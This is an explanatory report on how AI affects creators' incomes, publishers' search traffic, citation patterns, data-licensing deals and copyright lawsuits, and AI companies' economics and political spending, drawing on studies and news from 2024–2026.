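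The link between algorithms and inequality is only a correlation across a few platforms, which also attract different kinds of creators. In 2024, 58% of the Twitter group made adult content. The exponents also describe different parts of each group, because the Pareto formula fits almost half of the creators on YouTube but only the top 5% on Twitter, who earn more than about $2,100 a month. Because many of the most successful creators hide their earnings, Strauss and colleagues had to estimate some of the highest earnings from subscriber numbers and other data.

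Instagram's exponent fell from about 1.1 in 2021 to 0.84 in 2024, which would be a large rise in inequality. But the estimate is sensitive to the method, and three years of data are too few to establish a trend.

### Recommended songs and sponsored creators

Spotify's automated playlists seem to favour established artists. *Is Spotify's AI 'killing' Australian music?* (Malik and Morrow, 2026) covers 2.27 million tracks and 5,000 playlists in seven English-speaking countries, collected in February 2025. The automated playlists drew on only a quarter as many different tracks as those compiled by Spotify's editors, and in every country they closely resembled the American ones. Established artists made 77% of the American tracks in the sample but only 22% of the Australian ones, so copying American tastes puts newer Australian artists at a disadvantage.

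The playlists show what Spotify offered but not what people played. The gap in variety would also mean less if the sample contained fewer or shorter automated playlists than editorial ones. Still, automated playlists based on past listening could make success more unequal, as sorting songs by downloads did in the Music Lab. A platform can also use recommendations to limit the reach of some works, as Deezer does with the AI tracks it detects.

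Advertisers' payments to creators have become more concentrated too. CreatorIQ's *Top 10% of Creators Earned 62% of Payments in 2025* (2026) reports that the top 10% of creators received 62% of brand payments, up from 53% in 2023, and the top 1% received 21%, up from 15%. These figures come from a single vendor, which sells software for managing creator campaigns, and have no demonstrated link to AI. The percentages could also have risen just because brands hired many more small creators.

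### How an AI answer replaces a page of links

A traditional search engine lists pages, and the reader chooses which to open. An AI search system retrieves several pages, writes an answer from them and cites some of them. Readers who are satisfied with the answer don't visit the pages. A website that contributes to an answer may therefore not be cited, and even a cited website may get no visitors from it.

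*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the websites that AI models read with those they cited in about 14,000 answers from spring 2025. Perplexity's models typically read ten relevant websites and cited five. Google's Gemini models gave no clickable source in 92% of their answers. These answers came from models that developers can connect to their own software, so Google's public search page may have treated its sources differently.

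Google often places a summary called an AI Overview above its usual search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Almost 30% of the websites cited in the Overviews were missing from the first page of ordinary results, so a site can now reach readers without ranking highly. But at least half of the cited pages carried advertising, which earns the publisher nothing if the reader stops at the summary.

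A Pew Research Center study of 900 American Google users found a click rate of just 1% on sources cited in Google's AI overviews, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*.

### Which websites AI search cites

Most citations in AI answers go to a small number of websites. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examined about 33,000 citations of news outlets from March to May 2025.

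| Models from | Share of the 20 most-cited outlets | Gini coefficient | Outlets cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 67% | 0.83 | 707 |
| Google | 32% | 0.69 | 881 |
| Perplexity | 29% | 0.77 | 1,430 |

Reuters and the Associated Press together received 35% of the news citations from OpenAI's models. Perplexity's top 20 outlets received a smaller share of its citations than Google's top 20 did, but Perplexity's Gini coefficient is higher because its models cited many outlets only once or twice.

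Citations of all kinds of websites are also concentrated. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the 25 most-cited sites received 16% to 32% of citations from four AI search engines. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) tracked searches about four consumer industries and found Gini coefficients for citations ranging from 0.67 for Perplexity to 0.78 for Google's AI Mode.

Ordinary search also favours a few large sites, so none of these figures shows that AI search is more concentrated than what it replaces. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) compares where people went from ChatGPT with where they went from Google, using browsing records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025.

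Visits from ChatGPT were much less concentrated than visits from Google. They were as spread out as if about 180 websites had shared them equally, compared with about 50 for Google. Reddit, Amazon and TikTok received larger shares of the visits from Google, while reference sites and academic publishers received larger shares of those from ChatGPT. Individual households did not visit a wider range of sites through ChatGPT. The wider overall spread seems to come from different households visiting different specialist sites.

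Dividing visits more fairly among websites helps them less if there are fewer visits overall. People clicked through to another website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Total visits were closer, at about 41 per 100 ChatGPT sessions and 51 per 100 Google searches, because some sessions led to many visits. But one session can contain several questions that would each have been a separate Google search. Sites funded by advertising received a much smaller share of the visits from ChatGPT than of those from Google.

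### Publishers' lost visits

Abu-Fadel reports that visits from Google Search to hundreds of publishers fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, according to Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers. That was twice the previous year's rate of decline.

Small publishers have lost the largest share of their search traffic. Over two years, search traffic fell by 60% for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47% for medium-sized sites and 22% for those with more than 100,000, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). If small sites had started with 20% of search visits and large sites with the other 80%, these losses would have reduced the small sites' share to about 11%.

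These figures may exaggerate the difference. If Chartbeat grouped publishers by their size at the end of the period, any that had lost most of their readers would count as small. Large publishers can also lose much of their search traffic. Southern (2026), in *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*, reports that Ziff Davis, a large publisher, said its unpaid traffic from Google had fallen by about that much.

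Total page views on the sites Chartbeat tracks fell only 6% between 2024 and 2025. More readers came directly or through apps and email, which helps well-known publishers, whose names are again a complementary asset. Chatbots supplied less than 1% of the page views that came from other sites, far too few to replace the lost search traffic.

It is harder to say how much of the decline AI Overviews caused. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied. If that reduction applies wherever an overview appears, and overviews appear on 13.7% of searches, total clicks would fall by about 5%. The 13.7% figure comes from trending searches, which are rarely phrased as questions, so the share across all searches may be higher. If half of all searches were questions, overviews would appear on about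 37% of searches and total clicks would fall by about 14%. Both estimates are well below the 40% decline, so other causes probably matter too.

People may search less once they use chatbots. Shi and colleagues found that households' use of ordinary search engines rose briefly after they started using ChatGPT regularly, then fell by about 39% after 20 to 30 weeks. The households chose when to start, so this does not prove that ChatGPT caused the fall.

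The best causal estimate for a single website is much smaller. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions. Google introduced overviews in the United States in May 2024, but not in most of the places where people read those versions. By the end of that year, overviews had reduced search visits to the English articles by about 5%, or roughly 100 million visits a month. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole loss occurred there, American visits fell by 12% to 14%. Google has since expanded overviews, so the current effect may be larger.

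Some sites gain from AI search. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) found that it increased activity on Reddit, where people discuss their own experiences. A summary can replace a page of facts more easily than it can replace a conversation. The increase was smaller when people could ask the AI follow-up questions, so it may not last as search becomes more like chatting.

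### Do language models favour famous research?

Citations help scientists win jobs and grants. If researchers ask a language model what to read, the papers it tends to recommend could affect whose careers advance.

Models tend to name well-known papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) asked ten models for references and checked which references existed. The real papers had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in the same fields. An earlier experiment by Algaba and colleagues, summarised in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), also found that models favour highly cited papers and prestigious journals.

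The comparison with a typical paper may overstate the models' bias, because people also cite famous papers most. In a field with one paper that has 900 citations and nine that have 11 each, the typical paper has 11 citations, but the famous one has 90% of the total. A model that copied human habits exactly would name the famous paper nine times out of ten. To show that models increase inequality, researchers have to compare the models' choices with people's choices.

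*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested which papers eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would cite. The models were given the real titles and abstracts of papers on one topic in machine learning. To hide how well known the papers were, the researchers invented the authors' names, randomized the dates and left out citation counts. Each time, a model saw 30 of the 120 papers and could cite at most ten.

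Each model gave between 23% and 30% of its citations to the twelve papers it cited most. Random choice would have given the top twelve 15.6%, since some papers always come out ahead by chance. The models also cited largely the same papers, even when the models came from different companies. Using several models instead of one would therefore help only a little, and the best mixture still left 55% of the excess concentration.

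Eight human experts who did part of the same task showed no such shared preference, but one of them did most of the work, so the comparison is weak evidence about experts in general. The models were not shown information about fame, so it cannot explain their shared preference unless they recognised papers from their training data. They may all prefer a certain kind of abstract. If so, unknown researchers could benefit from writing that way, but if one model overlooks a paper, the others probably will too.

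### What scientists gain from using AI

Evidence on what scientists actually cite is more encouraging. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of AI writing in the abstracts of 2.1 million papers posted online before formal publication. After their first paper with such signs, researchers produced 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the field, than similar researchers who had not adopted AI.

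Authors with Asian names who worked in Asia gained the most, 43% to 89%, while those with European names in English-speaking countries gained 24% to 46%. AI seems to reduce the disadvantage of writing in a second language, another form of skill compression.

After adopting AI, authors cited papers that were about four months newer and had 2% fewer citations than those they cited before, relative to other authors. Kusumegi and colleagues also studied what people opened after Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, its search engine, in 2023. Compared with people who came from Google, Bing users moved towards newer and less-cited papers and opened books 26% more often. A chatbot that can search may find obscure work that a model answering from memory would not mention.

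The study does not prove that AI caused the extra output. Researchers who are about to write more may also be more likely to try AI, and the detector can only identify adopters when they post a paper. Higher output also does not imply more good papers. Among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex language were less likely to pass peer review, the reverse of the usual pattern. If editors can no longer treat good writing as a sign of careful work, they may rely more on an author's reputation or university. That would help established researchers, much as known sellers of pictures benefit when searching takes more effort.

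In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), later accepted by *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025, most of them from before generative AI. Scientists who used AI methods, such as software that classifies images, published three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. Their lead remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, although AI users may still have had better funding or more able colleagues.

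Papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics than other papers. Hao and colleagues used a language model to place each paper as a point in a mathematical space, with similar papers close together, and measured how wide an area a random sample of papers covered. The area was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for other papers. The most likely reason is that AI methods need a lot of data, so researchers who use them gather in fields where data already exist.

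AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, too few to have much effect so far, so the 4.63% figure does not apply to science as a whole. The risk is that the personal rewards will draw more scientists towards the same data-rich problems.

### Similar ideas from different people

Attention can concentrate on a few names without ideas becoming more alike. A single newspaper that everyone reads could still print ten different stories. The reverse is also possible. On the stock-image site that Goldberg and Lam studied, AI images clustered around similar content, but sales did not become more concentrated among sellers.

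*When everyone gets the same spark* (Vogel, Förderer and Tucker, 2026) tests whether YouTube creators who use the same AI start to resemble one another. It examines YouTube's Inspiration Tab, which suggests ideas, openings and storylines for videos but does not make them. The study compares creators in the United States and Europe, not all of whom had access to the tab.

Access to the tool increased the number of videos by about 4%. Creators' new videos became more similar to their own earlier ones, but no more similar to other people's. The suggestions seem to have encouraged creators to repeat what had worked for them. Their total views rose by about 12%, but views per video fell, perhaps because a few creators gained much more than the rest. Vogel and colleagues found no significant increase in new creators, so the tool mainly helped people who already had a channel.

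An experiment at *The Washington Post* gives reason to doubt that AI search makes everyone read about the same few subjects. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, studied 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's website in late 2024. A randomly chosen group saw an AI answer with links above the normal results. The ten most popular topics fell from 41% to 37% of what readers consumed. But readers also had more in common, because the answers exposed more of them to both the main topics and smaller ones.

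Most of this change came from the AI's answers, which Lee and colleagues counted as read whenever they appeared on the screen. Readers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched more often, so they opened about 6% more articles overall. All of those extra visits went to *The Washington Post* because the AI searched only the newspaper's archive. On Google or ChatGPT, searching more often but opening fewer articles per search could introduce readers to more topics while sending fewer of them to the publishers that covered those topics.

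## What platforms, rights holders and AI companies keep

A publisher earns no advertising income from readers who stop at an AI answer, but the AI company may pay the publisher for a licence. Record labels, book publishers and stock-image companies have begun to collect similar payments. Their catalogues are complementary assets, and their contracts determine how much of the money reaches the people who made the works. Most are secret, but the known terms suggest that creators often receive little. AI companies take in far more than they are known to pay for licences, but it is much less clear that they will keep this money as profit.

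### What a platform takes from each sale

Deezer keeps about 30% of its revenue, and the stock-image site that Goldberg and Lam studied keeps 67% of the net price of each picture. Amazon pays self-published authors 70% of the price of most e-books that cost between $2.99 and $9.99, and 35% for most others.

A platform that takes the same percentage from AI and human works loses nothing when AI works replace human ones at the same price. Suppose customers buy 100 human-made pictures at $3 each, and the site keeps $2 from each sale. After AI pictures arrive at the same price, customers buy 70 human-made pictures and 60 AI ones. The human sellers' income falls from $100 to $70, while the site's rises from $200 to $260. A subscription platform gains only if the extra works attract new subscribers or keep existing ones.

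### How a licence fee reaches a musician

A label usually owns the recording of a song, and a music publisher usually controls the rights to its words and melody, so an AI company may need permission from both. Suppose the company pays a label $10 million for a year's use of its recordings. The percentages below are invented, but what the artists receive depends on terms like these.

| Contract term | Example | Left for artists |
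|---|---|---|
| Part of the fee that the label assigns to particular recordings | 60% | $6 million |
| Artists' share of that licence income | 50% | $3 million |
| Part of the artists' share that repays earlier advances | 40% | $1.8 million |

The label keeps $8.2 million, including $1.2 million that it credits against what artists owe it. If the contracts gave artists 20% of licence income instead of 50%, artists would receive $720,000. Some labels have also obtained shares in AI companies, which are harder to divide among artists than cash.

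Session musicians, who play on other artists' recordings, usually receive a fee for the session and depend on a union agreement for later payments. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner, two of the three major labels. Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing* reports the union's allegation that the labels licensed recordings to the AI companies Suno and Udio, whose software generates complete songs, without paying the musicians.

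The case depends on one clause in the union agreement, which requires labels to notify the union and negotiate payment when they put a recording to a "new use" (Houghton, 2026, *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*). The union argues that AI training is a new use. The labels reply that the clause sets no rate for AI, so the two sides should settle the matter in contract talks rather than in court. In September the judge was still considering the labels' request to dismiss the case.

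Houghton writes that labels keep 100% of the proceeds from such deals. That conclusion is too strong while the contracts remain confidential. The lawsuit also concerns session musicians, so featured artists may have better terms. If the case goes ahead, the labels may have to disclose their AI contracts.

### What 73 data deals reveal

Creators' shares are just as hard to find in other industries. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) covers 73 publicly reported data deals from 2016 to 2025. Only six mention sharing revenue with the people who produced the data, and 57 have no disclosed price. OpenAI was the buyer in 24.

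| Seller | Buyer | Material | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | News | $250 million over five years |
| Taylor & Francis | Microsoft and an unnamed company | Academic works | $75 million in two deals |
| Reddit | Google | Users' posts | $60 million a year |
| Wiley | An unnamed technology company | Academic works | $44 million |
| Shutterstock | Amazon, Apple, Google and OpenAI | Images | $25–50 million each |
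| HarperCollins | An unnamed company | Books | $2,500 per book |

The disclosed prices add up to $677.3 million. The total is rough because it counts one year of Reddit's deal but all five years of News Corp's, and uses the lowest figure for Shutterstock. News Corp, Shutterstock and Taylor & Francis account for about 63% of it. Large deals are probably more likely to become public, so the real market may be less concentrated.

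The HarperCollins deal is the only one of the six with a known payment to creators. The company offered authors half of a $5,000 fee for each book and let them refuse. Reddit had made $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

Jia and colleagues conclude that creators' royalties round to zero. But a deal that does not mention revenue sharing can still bring creators some money. Shutterstock, for example, pays contributors from a fund when it licenses their work for AI training, though none of its deals is among the six deals studied. The findings are therefore better evidence of secrecy than of what creators receive.

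Many of the deals also pay a flat fee. If the AI company's revenue grows tenfold, the publisher and its authors receive nothing extra until the contract ends. A share of revenue would earn them more in that case, but less if the AI product failed.

### The labels' deals with Suno and Udio

The major labels sued Suno and Udio in 2024, then began to settle in late 2025. *Der KI-Round-up* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the majors and some slightly smaller music companies had licences with some AI companies.

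| Label | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Warner | Licensed | Licensed |
| Universal | Suing | Licensed |
| Sony | Suing | Still suing in June 2026 |

Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) reports Sony's position on Udio. Suno has also signed deals with BMG and Believe. In September 2026 it replaced all its earlier models with a new family called v6. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026), Suno trained v6 on licensed music and data about its users' preferences, but on nothing from Universal or Sony. The two labels dispute this and have filed a new lawsuit accusing Suno of finding a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, according to Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026).

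If Suno can make a competitive product without the catalogues of two major labels, no single catalogue is essential, and each owner has less power to demand a high licence fee. Suno also has data that the labels lack, because it makes two versions of each song and records which one the user prefers. Every new customer therefore helps it improve.

Neither Suno nor the labels have published how much Suno pays. ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026) reports that the labels receive part of Suno's revenue and decide how to divide it among artists. The article gives the wrong year for the Believe deal, so its account of the terms needs confirmation.

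Licences from Suno alone could not replace much lost streaming income, even if labels passed on every dollar. Suno had more than two million paying subscribers in February, according to NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026). If each paid $10 a month, Suno would take in roughly $240 million a year. A 20% share for rights holders would be $48 million, less than half a percent of the $11 billion that Spotify paid the music industry in 2025.

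Other AI products let fans alter existing songs. Universal and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs announced a platform for this in September, Angelo (2026) reports in *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform*. It will include only artists who agree to take part, according to Лубнина (2026) in *«Еще недавно это звучало бы безумно»*. Spotify plans to launch a similar tool in early 2027 and is considering charging $4 to $5 a month, according to *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026).

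If these services pay artists each time someone remixes their songs, famous artists will probably earn the most, as they do from licensing their voices. Payment for training doesn't have to depend on fame, because a model can also learn how a violin sounds from an obscure recording.

### Does payment follow catalogue size?

Even a flat price per work brings owners of large catalogues far more money. At $1 a track, a label with three million tracks would receive $3 million, and a musician with ten tracks would receive $10. Having the contract reviewed might cost the musician more than that. As with stock images, owners of small catalogues may get no offer.

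The price per work varies widely across the public deals. The stock-image company Freepik sold access to most of its 200 million images for about $6 million, or roughly three cents each, while HarperCollins asked $5,000 for a book. Books are longer and take more work to produce, and stock pictures are easier for AI companies to replace. Catalogue size therefore matters most when comparing owners of similar works.

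A flat price can still make income more equal among creators than ordinary sales do. If a bestseller and an obscure novel each bring their authors $2,500, the obscure novel's author gains more relative to their usual income. Large publishers may gain the most while authors' incomes become slightly more equal.

### The Anthropic authors' settlement

The settlement between Anthropic and a group of authors and publishers came close to a flat price. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI on books was fair use, which under American law allows some copying without permission. But he found that fair use did not cover keeping a permanent library of pirated copies.

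Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 books, or roughly $3,100 each before lawyers' fees and other costs. Alsup gave the agreement preliminary approval that September. To qualify, a book had to meet four conditions:

- Anthropic had downloaded it from one of two pirate libraries, Library Genesis or Pirate Library Mirror.
- It had an ISBN or an Amazon identification number.
- Someone had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication.
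- The registration came before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication.

The registration rules left out many foreign and self-published authors, who often don't register their books in the United States. For most trade books, the default was an equal split between author and publisher. At $3,000 a book, a publisher with 10,000 qualifying titles would receive $15 million, and an author with one would receive $1,500.

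The settlement was worth more than twice the combined disclosed prices of the 73 deals. But it compensated rights holders for past piracy and gave Anthropic no licence for future training. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that buys one copy of a book, scans it and trains on it owes the author nothing more. The $3,000 is therefore a poor guide to what authors could charge for a training licence.

### Market dilution in court

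Authors would have a stronger claim to regular payment if courts accepted that AI harms them by filling the market with competing works. Judge Vince Chhabria took this idea seriously in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which he decided two days after Alsup's ruling. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books.

In a fair use case, courts consider, among other factors, whether the copying harms the market for the original. The authors argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria rejected both arguments. Llama could not reproduce more than about 50 words of any of the books, and the lost fees counted only if the authors already had a right to charge for training.

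Chhabria thought a third argument was much stronger. A model trained on novels can help people produce huge numbers of new ones, which may take sales from the originals without copying a sentence. He thought readers would probably still buy books by famous authors, but an unknown writer might struggle to get noticed. This kind of dilution may be happening among self-published novels.

Meta won because the authors had barely made this argument and offered no meaningful evidence for it, while Meta presented an expert analysis that found no effect on their book sales. Chhabria stressed that his decision covered only these thirteen authors and did not make Meta's training lawful in general.

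Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue fell for novels with no AI text, and evidence like this would help future plaintiffs. Plaintiffs may also have to link the loss to the company they are suing. An author whose sales fell by 20% might not know whether the competing books came from Llama or ChatGPT, or whether the model would have written them equally well without the author's work.

Judges disagree on the theory. Alsup rejected it in the Anthropic case and compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. The US Copyright Office had supported it in a report published before both rulings, but courts do not have to follow the Office.

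Later lawsuits have given rights holders ways to win without proving dilution. In August 2026 Universal and Sony added a claim that Suno bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading. Music Business Worldwide reports that Suno admitted obtaining training audio from YouTube but disputed the labels' right to bring the claim. Like the piracy claim against Anthropic, this one concerns how the company got the files. A Munich court ruled against Suno in July in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, but German law has no general fair use rule. In September the two sides in Universal and Sony's case against Suno were still gathering evidence, although Tech Times had expected a fair use ruling on AI music that summer.

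### A model of digital superstars

How much AI companies could pay creators depends on how much the companies earn and keep. *The Macroeconomics of Superstars* (Korinek and Ng, 2017) applies the idea of a superstar to companies. In its model, a superstar company pays a fixed cost for software that only it can use, and the software takes over a fraction γ of the tasks needed to make a product. The software can serve any number of customers at no extra cost, so each unit costs the company 1 − γ times what it costs traditional competitors.

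The company multiplies its cost per unit by a markup, which is the lower of

1 / (1 − γ) and ε / (ε − 1)

The first formula gives the traditional competitors' price, and the second gives the most profitable price for a company without competitors. The symbol ε (epsilon) measures how strongly customers respond to price, and must be above 1 for the second formula. If ε is 2, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%.

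Suppose a traditional company spends $100 on each unit and sells 100 of them, and ε is 2.

| Tasks done by software | Cost per unit | Price | Units sold | Paid to workers and owners of equipment | Profit before the fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $100 | 100 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 20% | $80 | $100 | 100 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| 50% | $50 | $100 | 100 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 80% | $20 | $40 | 625 | $12,500 | $12,500 |

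Until the software does half the work, the company charges the old price and keeps the whole saving. Customers gain nothing, and workers and equipment owners lose exactly what the company gains. After that, the company earns more by cutting its price to increase sales. Its profit stays at half of revenue, and spending on workers and equipment recovers.

The recovery depends on customers buying much more when the price falls. If the price elasticity of demand, ε, is 1 or less, the company never cuts its price and keeps every further saving. Creative markets may be closer to this case, because readers would not have time to read six times as many novels if the price fell to 40% of its old level.

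Competition lowers both price and profit. In the last row of the table, adding a second, equally good company cuts the price from $40 to about $27 and profit from a half to a quarter of revenue. With five such companies, the same formula gives a price of about $22 and a profit of a tenth of revenue. If everyone could use the software for free, the price would fall to $20 and the profit would disappear.

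### Do AI companies fit the model?

Like the superstars Korinek and Ng describe, AI companies have high fixed costs and fast-growing sales. OpenAI's revenue rose from more than $3.5 billion in 2024, according to Jia and colleagues, to an annual rate of about $50 billion by late November 2026. The newer figure, which had barely changed in two months, comes from The Wall Street Journal, as reported in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). The disclosed prices in the 73 deals equal only about 1.4% of a year's revenue at that rate, although many deals are missing from the total.

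OpenAI does not yet make a profit. In the third quarter of 2026, it had about $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). It spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received. Much of a fast-growing company's spending may pay for future products, so a loss now does not rule out large profits later.

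Two of the economic model's assumptions fit AI companies poorly. Each answer uses computing power, so serving another customer is not free. The fixed cost also recurs, because a company that stops training new AI models soon falls behind.

Competitors also limit what a company can charge for a good model. Google's Gemini 4 Neon matched two of Anthropic's leading models as a coding agent at about half the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put further pressure on prices. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

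A company whose model has only a short lead over open models has little time to recover the cost of training. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and earns $500 million a month above its running costs, until an equally good open model drives that margin to zero. With a three-month lead, the company recovers only $1.5 billion of the training cost and loses $500 million. With a six-month lead, it earns $3 billion and makes a profit of $1 billion.

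Cheap open models are close to the free software in Korinek and Ng's example. Many companies can run the same model for customers, so competition should push its price towards the cost of computing and pass most of the savings to users. A designer who pays less for AI keeps more of each fee, unless rival designers cut their prices.

Sellers of scarce computing equipment can still earn a great deal. Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, had net income of $65.3 billion on quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). It kept about 56 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit. AI companies that depend on its chips pass part of their customers' money on to Nvidia.

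AI companies could also protect their margins with other complementary assets. A business that has built its software around one company's model may pay more to avoid switching, and Google can place its AI in products that people already use. Open models may also fall further behind, because their developers have to pay for training. If those developers stopped publishing their best models, the leading companies could charge more for longer.

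## Whether wealth from AI buys power over AI rules

AI companies and their investors have put tens of millions of dollars into American elections, but the largest industry-backed group lost every close race it entered in the November 2026 general election. Companies can also influence AI rules by lobbying officials, supplying technical advice and offering investment, and they already decide how their own models behave.

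### How money can reach a law

Campaign money can help a friendly candidate win or frighten an unfriendly one. Lobbying money pays people to meet officials, write briefings and suggest amendments. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that lobbyists mostly help lawmakers who already agree with them. A lawmaker with a small staff can do more for a cause if a company supplies the research, so lobbying can affect policy without changing anyone's mind.

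Companies also have expertise that officials lack. A regulator who wants to know whether a new model could help someone build a weapon may have to ask the company that trained it. Even honest answers can favour the company if it chooses which tests to run. A government with its own testing staff depends less on the company's answers.

Governments may also depend on a company's investment or services. Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that officials need businesses to provide jobs and tax revenue, so they try to please companies even without being asked. A governor who wants a data centre may offer a tax break before any lobbyist calls. An agency that uses one company's model every day has a similar reason to keep that company happy. Neither would show up in records of political spending.

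### Why a few companies organise more easily than millions of people

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups often defeat much larger ones. A favourable law benefits everyone in a group, including members who did nothing to get it, so each member would rather let the others pay. One member will pay for the whole campaign alone only if

F × V > C

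where V is the group's total gain from the law, F is that member's share of the gain, and C is the cost of the campaign.

Suppose that weakening a law would bring three AI companies $1 billion each and cost a million illustrators $5,000 each, or $5 billion in total. If a campaign on either side costs $50 million, any one of the companies would pay for it alone. The illustrators could match it with $50 each, but no single contribution of $50 would change the result, so they may do nothing even though together they have more at stake than the companies.

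Olson thought large groups could solve this problem by giving members something that others don't get, such as a union's legal advice. Organising is also easier when the harm is local and people only have to vote. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved in AI politics, reports that voters in ten states voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026.

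*Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) describes a circle in which companies use money to gain political power and then use that power to make more money. Zingales named it after the Medici, the banking family that came to rule Florence. A company with few competitors has more profit to spend on politics and more to lose from new rules. If it can get rules that keep rivals out, its profits are safer.

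It is not obvious which AI rules would make the leading companies richer. Weak rules could save them money, but strict ones could keep out smaller rivals. Gage notes that critics of regulation make this argument about strict rules. Companies would also need profits before they could use them to influence the rules, and AI companies' profits are still uncertain.

### What money buys in American politics

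Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. Support from people at the 90th percentile of income and from major interest groups helped predict whether the government adopted a policy within four years. Once Gilens and Page accounted for both, the views of people in the middle of the income distribution made almost no difference.

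Middle-income people still often got what they wanted, because they usually agreed with the well-off. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the well-off got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Gilens and Page could reply that people who win only when richer people agree with them have little power of their own. Neither study shows how much power a billionaire has, because the well-off in both are people at the 90th income percentile, such as well-paid professionals.

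Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) argued in *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* that companies would spend far more on politics if money reliably bought policy. Candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on the 2000 national elections, when the federal budget was nearly $2 trillion. Defence companies gave about $10.6 million and received $134 billion in contracts. In the studies they reviewed of donations and congressional votes, about three quarters of the estimates showed no significant effect or one in the wrong direction. They concluded that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics.

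That conclusion predates the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which let corporations spend unlimited amounts on elections. Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, argues in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that this spending now shapes who can run for office and what they do once elected.

A group can also have more influence than its small donations suggest. In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), Chamon and Kaplan point out that a group can threaten to fund a lawmaker's opponent, and if the lawmaker gives in, the group never has to spend the money. Donations can also buy access. Kalla and Broockman (2016) ran an experiment in which an activist group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials attended three to four times as often when the office had learned that the visitors were donors. A meeting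 doesn't guarantee a lawmaker's vote, but people without access can't make their case.

Election results alone are a poor guide to whether money helps candidates win. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) covers outside spending, meaning money spent by groups other than the candidates' campaigns. In the 2026 general election, the side with more outside spending won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, or 69%, yet only 44% of the $3.2 billion spent went to the winning side. Money can look more effective than it is because donors often support candidates who would win anyway, and less effective because they put the largest sums into seats they fear losing.

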